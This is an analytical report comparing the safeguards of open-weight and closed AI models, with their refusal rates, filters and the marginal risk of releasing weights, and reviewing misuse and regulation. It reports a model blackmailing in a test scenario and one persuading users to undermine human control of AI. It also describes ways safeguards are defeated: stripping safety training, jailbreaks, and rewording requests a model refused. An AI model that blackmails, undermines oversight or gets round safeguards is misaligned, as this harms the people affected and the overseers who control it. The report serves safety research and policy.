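The opposite case, a closed model from a Chinese developer, is rarer still in these evaluations. The closest examples are Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3. Qwen3.8-Max, which Zhou and colleagues reached through Alibaba's cloud service, had the highest harm rate in SEAM. Kimi K3 was available only as a service when CAISI and UK AISI tested it, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. Both results suggest that a developer's practice matters more than whether the public can download the weights. But Alibaba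 and Moonshot meant to publish these models, so neither result shows how a Chinese company would train a model it planned to keep closed.

### Developers' accounts of their safety training

If developers are the cause, their own accounts should help explain the differences. Z.ai published its own coding results for GLM-5.2 but, according to CAISI, none on the model's safeguards, resistance to hijacking or hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the company deliberately added data and training environments that made GLM-5.3 better at finding security flaws.

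This record is consistent with Z.ai putting more effort into skill than into refusals, but it doesn't prove it. A company can train refusals without reporting the results, and GLM-5.2 does refuse openly malicious requests, so it probably had some refusal training. Anthropic's tests suggest that Z.ai's two weeks of work on GLM-5.3's safeguards before releasing the weights had little effect.

Moonshot describes removing knowledge of hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro rather than training it to refuse. This may not explain the model's good result in Arena's ranking, because Arena measured whether an agent helped, and a model with less hacking knowledge could still try to help.

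Even a detailed description of safety training is a poor guide to a model's behaviour, because developers can use the same methods but choose different limits on what a model will answer. Amazon says it used two standard methods to govern how its Nova models behave, including on safety. These were supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers guide further training. Nova Pro nevertheless refused only about 9% of the clearly dangerous prompts in *RefusalBench*.

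Other experiments show that open-weight models can refuse strictly. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B refused 98% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks before any extra training, and its harm score was 0.02. That is lower than the 5.5% Yildirim recorded for Claude Opus 4.5, although the two studies may have used different tasks and settings. DeepSeek 3.2's results in Yildirim's study are therefore weak evidence even about other Chinese open-weight models.

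### The missing filter

Some of the gap as released comes from how evaluators set up their tests. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 without a filter and the closed models with theirs. Running one model both ways shows how much the filter contributes. Agarwal did this with Kimi K3, comparing Moonshot's own service with a copy of the official weights that another company hosted without a filter. The test included harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

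| Version of Kimi K3 | Refused harmless prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Official weights, no filter | 4.0% | 86.5% |
| Moonshot's service, filter on | 70% | 98% |

Without a filter, the model refused most of the unsafe prompts, which left few for the filter to block. The filter blocked most of those, but also most of the harmless prompts. So for openly unsafe requests, the lack of a filter explains only a small part of what a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 will do.

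One person did the audit, and an appendix lists quite different figures for the same test without explaining why. The model's reasoning was also on in one version and off in the other. This is less of a problem for the refusal results, because Agarwal could tell the empty answers returned by Moonshot's filter apart from the model's own. It has more effect on how to read a test of whether the model would try to persuade a user to undermine human control of AI. Kimi K3 tried in 7% of runs on Moonshot's service and 95% on the other host, but it is unclear how much of that difference came from the filter.

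Filters have a much larger effect in biology. Moonshot's filters returned nothing for 93.1% of the 1,273 questions in a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology. Anthropic's filters blocked 59% (757) before Claude Sonnet 4.6 could answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered nearly all the questions.

Such a filter may explain the conflicting evidence on how often Kimi K2.6 refuses. In *RefusalBench*, the model refused 95% of the biology prompts, including 91% of the harmless ones. CAISI, which ran the weights itself, found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, which suggests that K2.6 refuses relatively little when run from its weights. If *RefusalBench* reached K2.6 through Moonshot's service, the 95% figure probably reflects a filter that doesn't apply to downloaded copies of the model.

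Hacking gives the filter explanation its best support, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 attempted CAISI's exploit tasks once their filters were off.

### Copying the outputs of other models

Distillation is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested it might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Axios reported the unproven suggestion and got no reply from Z.ai.

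Distillation could produce a gap like the one evaluators see. A company that copies a closed model wants its answers to useful questions and has less reason to collect its refusals, so the copy may learn the model's capabilities without learning when to refuse. But if GLM-5.2 is a copy, it kept some caution, because it refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests. Distillation also can't explain why Gemini 3 Flash and Nova Pro refuse so little, unless they were copied too. A proper test would compare a known copy with its original and with an independently trained model. Without such a test, distillation remains the least supported of the explanations.

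### Refusals that stop at the chat window

Refusals learned in conversation often fail when a model has tools. If this affected open-weight models more than closed ones, the gap should be small in chat and larger for agents.

Some results fit this premise. Agarwal gave four models the same set of harmful chat prompts with a jailbreak and scored how much their answers would help, so lower scores are safer. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.032 and Kimi K3 0.048, while the closed models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.053 and 0.203. In a separate scenario that gave the model a reason to blackmail someone but didn't ask it to, DeepSeek V4 Pro resorted to blackmail in 98% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. DeepSeek's resistance to harmful requests evidently didn't extend to harm it had to recognise for itself. However, the scenario involved no tools, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

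Safety training also carries over weakly from chat to agent tasks in closed models, as Kumar and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4o a browser. This can therefore explain why agents built on either kind of model do more harm than chatbots. It explains the gap between open-weight and closed models only if developers of closed models do more safety training on agent tasks, or if their filters catch what the training misses.

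Extra training on agent tasks doesn't always make models safer, either. The method that halved Qwen2.5-7B's harm score made another model in the same study less safe, cutting its refusals from 94% to 88%. Developers who want to close this part of the gap have to check the effect on each model.

### Customers and laws

Permissive models have legitimate users, such as Hugging Face after its break-in. Hanna Foerster told Hall that some closed providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. A developer that can't check its users must either turn these people away or help everyone. A closed provider can avoid this choice by giving approved users a less restricted version, as Anthropic does. This would explain why the gap is widest on dual-use tasks, where many of the people asking have good reasons.

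Legal differences might also matter, but the evidence is thin. The European Union's AI Act has an exemption for open-source models, which could give their developers less reason to invest in safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the exemption does not cover frontier models. If so, it does not reduce the incentive for developers of the most capable open-weight models to invest in safeguards.

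In China, the clearest sign of legal or political influence is in answers to politically sensitive questions, rather than to harmful requests. CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking such questions and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI gives no cause for the difference. Moonshot may have trained the model to meet official expectations at home, or the model may reflect the Chinese text it learned from. Either way, a model's behaviour can differ by language, so a test in English might misjudge the refusals that Chinese users see. The evaluation didn't cover requests for help with crime, so it can't show whether refusals of those requests also differ by language.

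### The comparison nobody has made

The evidence most strongly supports two explanations: differences in what developers train their models to refuse, and the lack of a filter on open-weight models. The training differences best explain the wide spread among open-weight models and among closed ones. The lack of a filter matters most for hacking and biology, where many requests are ambiguous and trained refusals are least reliable. Incentives may help explain both the training differences and the lack of a filter.

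To measure how much each contributes, an evaluator would need one model in three forms: the closed service with its filters on, the same service with them off, and the published weights. The difference between the first two would show the effect of the filters, and the difference between the last two would show whether the developer had trained the public version differently. Muse Spark would be a natural candidate if Meta let outsiders switch the filters off. Separating the effect of openness from that of country would also require running the same test on a Chinese developer's model. The evaluator would need to test all three forms on the same agent tasks, both openly malicious and dual-use, because a model's results on one kind have often failed to predict its results on the other.

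## What the gap means for decisions to release weights

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know the release's marginal risk, which is how much more harm people could do with the model than they already can with other models and tools. Releasing a model that completes many harmful tasks adds little risk if a better one is already free to download. But if nothing as capable is available without safeguards, even a model that refuses nearly every harmful request can add a lot, because someone will probably remove its refusals.

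### How the baseline changes the answer

How much the release of GLM-5.3 appears to help attackers depends on what it is compared with. ExploitBench scores are a rough proxy for how much a model helps an attacker. GLM-5.2 scored about 20%, and Z.ai reported about 54% for GLM-5.3 and 78% for Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 therefore adds about 34 points over GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. It adds about 54 points over no AI at all, but that figure overstates the change because skilled attackers wrote exploits long before AI could.

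The comparison with Mythos 5 depends on how well its safeguards hold. When it refuses, an attacker can fall back on the best open-weight model. If p is the share of attempts in which Mythos 5 helps, then:

score before the release = p × 78 + (1 − p) × 20

score after the release = p × 78 + (1 − p) × 54

points added = (1 − p) × 34

| What attackers could already use | Points added by GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
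| No AI | 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34 |
| GLM-5.2, plus Mythos 5 helping in 10% of attempts | 31 |
| GLM-5.2, plus Mythos 5 helping in 50% of attempts | 17 |
| GLM-5.2, plus Mythos 5 helping every time | 0 |

An unprotected release adds more risk when closed models are better protected. The argument that open weights add little risk because closed models get jailbroken too therefore depends on p, which evaluators can measure. In Anthropic's own tests, p was near zero for Claude, but FAR.AI found two other closed models whose safeguards attackers could defeat with few resources.

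Benchmark scores leave out cost and privacy. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5, about 45 times the $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that most criminal groups aren't held back by any single task, so they would gain most from an agent they can run privately through every stage of an attack. On this view, an unmonitored mediocre model can add more risk than an excellent one behind a provider's filters.

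Using the previous open-weight model as the baseline also has a drawback, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Five releases that each add 7 points add 35 in total, more than GLM-5.3 did, but none would look like a large step. OpenAI relied partly on such a comparison when it published gpt-oss. A developer can similarly argue that a competitor will soon publish an equally capable model. If so, the release brings the harm forward by some months, and its marginal risk is the harm done in those months.

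### The lag as time to prepare

AISI regards the capability lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

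Finding a flaw protects nobody until the developer fixes it and users install the fix. In an Epoch AI experiment reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 access to fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what the fixes repaired and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

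The attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026 and took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to Linux.org.ru's *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian summary of the study. Each time, the model also rediscovered an undisclosed flaw that let it escape the browser's sandbox. Mozilla closed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. The same attempt on Google's Chrome failed, although it cost around $100,000.

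This was a research experiment, and an attacker would still have to draw people to the page. But it shows that attackers can use the fixes defenders write during the lag to find flaws. Epoch AI advises software developers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and to avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them.

The head start also goes only to defenders whom a closed provider admits. A hospital without security staff benefits from Project Glasswing if its suppliers repair their software and it installs the updates, but both steps can take longer than the four to eight months that most studies estimate for the lag. Nobody controls how long the lag lasts, and AISI considers it uncertain whether the gap will change, so defenders can't plan around a fixed date.

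### The case against irreversible release

The case for caution is that a developer that wrongly withholds its weights can still publish them later, but one that wrongly publishes them can't take them back. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". The risk can also grow after release as people build better tools around the model or train it further, so a test on the day of publication may underestimate it.

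Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that attackers adapt faster than defenders.

In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed," rather than a ban (quoted in Iaso, *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, 2026). The company also wants governments to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China and the large-scale copying of closed models' outputs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk," according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

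Iaso replies that Anthropic's demands amount to a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, makes the same complaint and points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. Whether they are right depends on what the mandatory test would measure. A model that reliably refuses could pass if a regulator tested the weights as published, but if the regulator tested a copy without safeguards, only a model with limited dangerous skills could pass, and the best open-weight models would be the most likely to fail.

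Anthropic would gain commercially if such a test kept its rivals' models off the market. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, also sees an inconsistency, because when the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic argued much the same case as the defenders of open weights. Neither point weakens the strongest part of Anthropic's argument, that published weights can't be recalled, which its critics don't dispute.

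### Defence, access and concentration of power

In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against banning or limiting open-weight models. Most large technology companies supported it. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it appeared, and Anthropic was then the only major AI laboratory that hadn't. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia releases such models and sells the chips that run them, so it too has a commercial interest.

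*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) gives the most detailed argument from defence. Saxe argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and have much more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before they release it. Skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation, so AI adds less to what they can do, while defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt it quickly. Saxe concludes that capable closed models should be widely available, with monitoring, and that American laboratories should release open weights more aggressively.

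Saxe also accepts that attackers can make open-weight models more useful to themselves by removing the safety training. His position therefore depends on defenders adopting the models faster than attackers do, and those defenders include hospitals and small businesses as well as software companies.

Clem Delangue of Hugging Face can cite his own company's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Axios also reports that Z.ai will scan the code of open-source projects whose maintainers ask. Z.ai's figures are self-reported and count flaws found rather than repaired, but they suggest that the skill that makes GLM-5.3 dangerous is useful to the people who maintain widely used software.

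Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says the clearest argument for releasing models openly is that it prevents a mass concentration of power and treats the technology as a public good. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports her view alongside the dispute between Huang and Amodei.

A US government decision in June 2026 supports Seger's argument. It barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models (Lambert and Xu, 2026, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*). A foreign company that had built its products on those models lost access to them, but it would have kept any model it had already downloaded. AISI counts this dependability as a benefit of open weights, along with privacy and the safety research that requires access to a model's internals. Released weights cannot be recalled,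 which protects ordinary users from losing access but also makes a dangerous release impossible to undo.

Releasing weights lets more people use a model, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Users of Kimi K3.1 Pro still depend on Moonshot for its successor. This weakens Seger's argument but does not refute it, because a company that can always fall back on a downloaded model can negotiate with a closed provider from a stronger position.

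*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) accepts much of the concern about misuse but argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so models such as GLM-5.3 would remain available even if American laboratories withheld their own weights. Safer American models could narrow the gap between open and closed models as released if users switched to them. They would do little about the gap that remains after safeguards are removed, because a person planning an attack could still choose the most dangerous model available.

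### Misuse on record

On 6 October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the warnings about models as capable as Mythos Preview had not come true. He wrote that people had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month, with "little public evidence that much has changed". If Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, he wrote, the world would have been more or less fine. He thought security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change.

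Lambert was answering people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Lambert regards such statements as predictions that the release of GLM-5.3 tested.

Three weeks later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) was less sure. Late October had brought so many disclosures of critical software flaws that some people called the month "Black October". He largely stands by his argument but is "nervous about it", and concedes that "fine" was a poor word for a costly period of forced repairs. The disclosures don't settle whether he was wrong, because they are reports of flaws rather than attacks, and defenders also use AI to find flaws.

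The public record does contain misuse, but it seldom identifies an open-weight model:

- In August, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used "open-source AI agents" against Taiwan's government, Axios reports. The phrase could refer to the agent software rather than the model, and the attack came before GLM-5.3's weights were public.
- Affiliates of two ransomware groups used AI agents against an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). They used commercial models through OpenRouter, which offers both open-weight and closed ones. A human approved each step, and when a model refused, the operator reworded the request.
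- In October, attackers stole password data from a European government body and left signs of having used an AI agent, as The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes. The summary of the attack doesn't name a model.
- Militants of Boko Haram in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks, according to reporting by The New York Times that Semafor cites.
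- In September it emerged that someone had used the closed model Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports.

This list is weak evidence that closed models cause more of the harm, because closed providers can see misuse and report it. They may still cause more, since they are more capable and more people use them. Anthropic published accounts of criminals and spies using Claude to run intrusions, but nobody can write such a report about a model that runs on an attacker's own computer. The ransomware case came to light because the operators left a directory with 8,257 logged messages exposed on the internet, which more careful criminals would not have done.

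The ransomware case also counts against Saxe's expectation that attackers will avoid models that someone else hosts. The ransomware operators accepted the risk of monitoring for the sake of convenience, at least until researchers found their files.

How much the absence of reports shows depends on how often investigators identify the model behind an attack. Suppose that they do so publicly in one case out of ten. Ten serious attacks with a downloaded model would then leave no trace in the public record about a third of the time:

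(1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If investigators identified the model half the time, the chance of hearing nothing would be about one in a thousand. The actual rate is unknown but probably low, because investigators can seldom tell which model produced a piece of text or code.

The lack of reported harm is much better evidence against a catastrophe. People would notice a crippled power grid or a week without banking even if no one could identify the model involved, and nothing of the kind had followed the release by the time Lambert wrote. His observation therefore counts against the most alarming forecasts for the first two months, but it provides little evidence about a moderate rise in ordinary crime or about attacks still in preparation.

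### Staged release and outside testing

Z.ai held back the GLM-5.3 weights while it worked on the safeguards, which is the clearest example of a staged release by a developer of a leading open-weight model. In the meantime, the company limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* calls this a "trusted access" programme.

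The work on safeguards was meant to address the gap between models as released, and Anthropic's tests suggest that it achieved little. Restricted access gave partners a head start against the gap that remains after safeguards are removed, but only of weeks, compared with about five months for Project Glasswing. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters, and a well-equipped laboratory could run compressed copies, according to *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, a post on the blog of the Italian company Noze.

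Other companies are building protections that users can add themselves. Mistral has released Shieldstral, an open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, and Cisco has released models that search code for flaws. A business can use Shieldstral, like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, to narrow the gap between open and closed models as released for its own customers, but the classifier can't narrow the gap that remains after someone removes the open model's safeguards.

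Government institutes can test for both gaps. Refusal tests measure how a model behaves as released, while tests of hacking skill indicate what an altered copy could do. The results can influence a release only if they come before it. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 also came after the weights were out. Late results can warn defenders and inform the next decision, but it was too late for Z.ai to withhold the weights.

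### American, European and Chinese rules

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain AI models in the 30 days before their release. Officials described the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August. The framework is voluntary and asks only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to submit them for testing. American open-weight models are exempt (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*; Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

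Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency, adds that the government might still review an exempt model if its capabilities later increase sharply. By then the weights might already be public. The framework also doesn't cover Chinese models, so neither Muse Spark Open nor GLM-5.3 would have needed review. It focuses on models whose providers can still correct a mistake after release, and addresses neither the gap as released nor the gap after removal.

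These details come from people who spoke to reporters, because the White House did not publish the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was still unclear which models it covered. The paper's full title calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, and executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky.

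The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The duty to reduce risks is broad enough to cover both gaps. The most important test for an open-weight model is of a copy with its safeguards removed, but the Act does not specify whether developers must run it.

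Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web, says Chinese rules aim mainly at political content and social stability rather than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. President Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing "human control" of AI. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in China, so they can affect what Z.ai's or Moonshot's own chatbot will answer but have little effect on a copy of the weights in another country.

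Governments have fewer options once the weights are released. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. Limits on advanced chips, which Anthropic favours, act earlier by making the next model harder to train. They could lengthen the capability lag and so give more time to prepare, but they don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

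An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is hopeless and urges governments to tighten the security of public and private computer systems instead. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also encouraged organisations to strengthen their basic protections and use AI in their defence. Stronger defences reduce the harm an altered model can do without relying on anyone's safeguards, and they work equally well against a jailbroken closed model. They have no obvious equivalent in biology, because people can't be protected with a software update.
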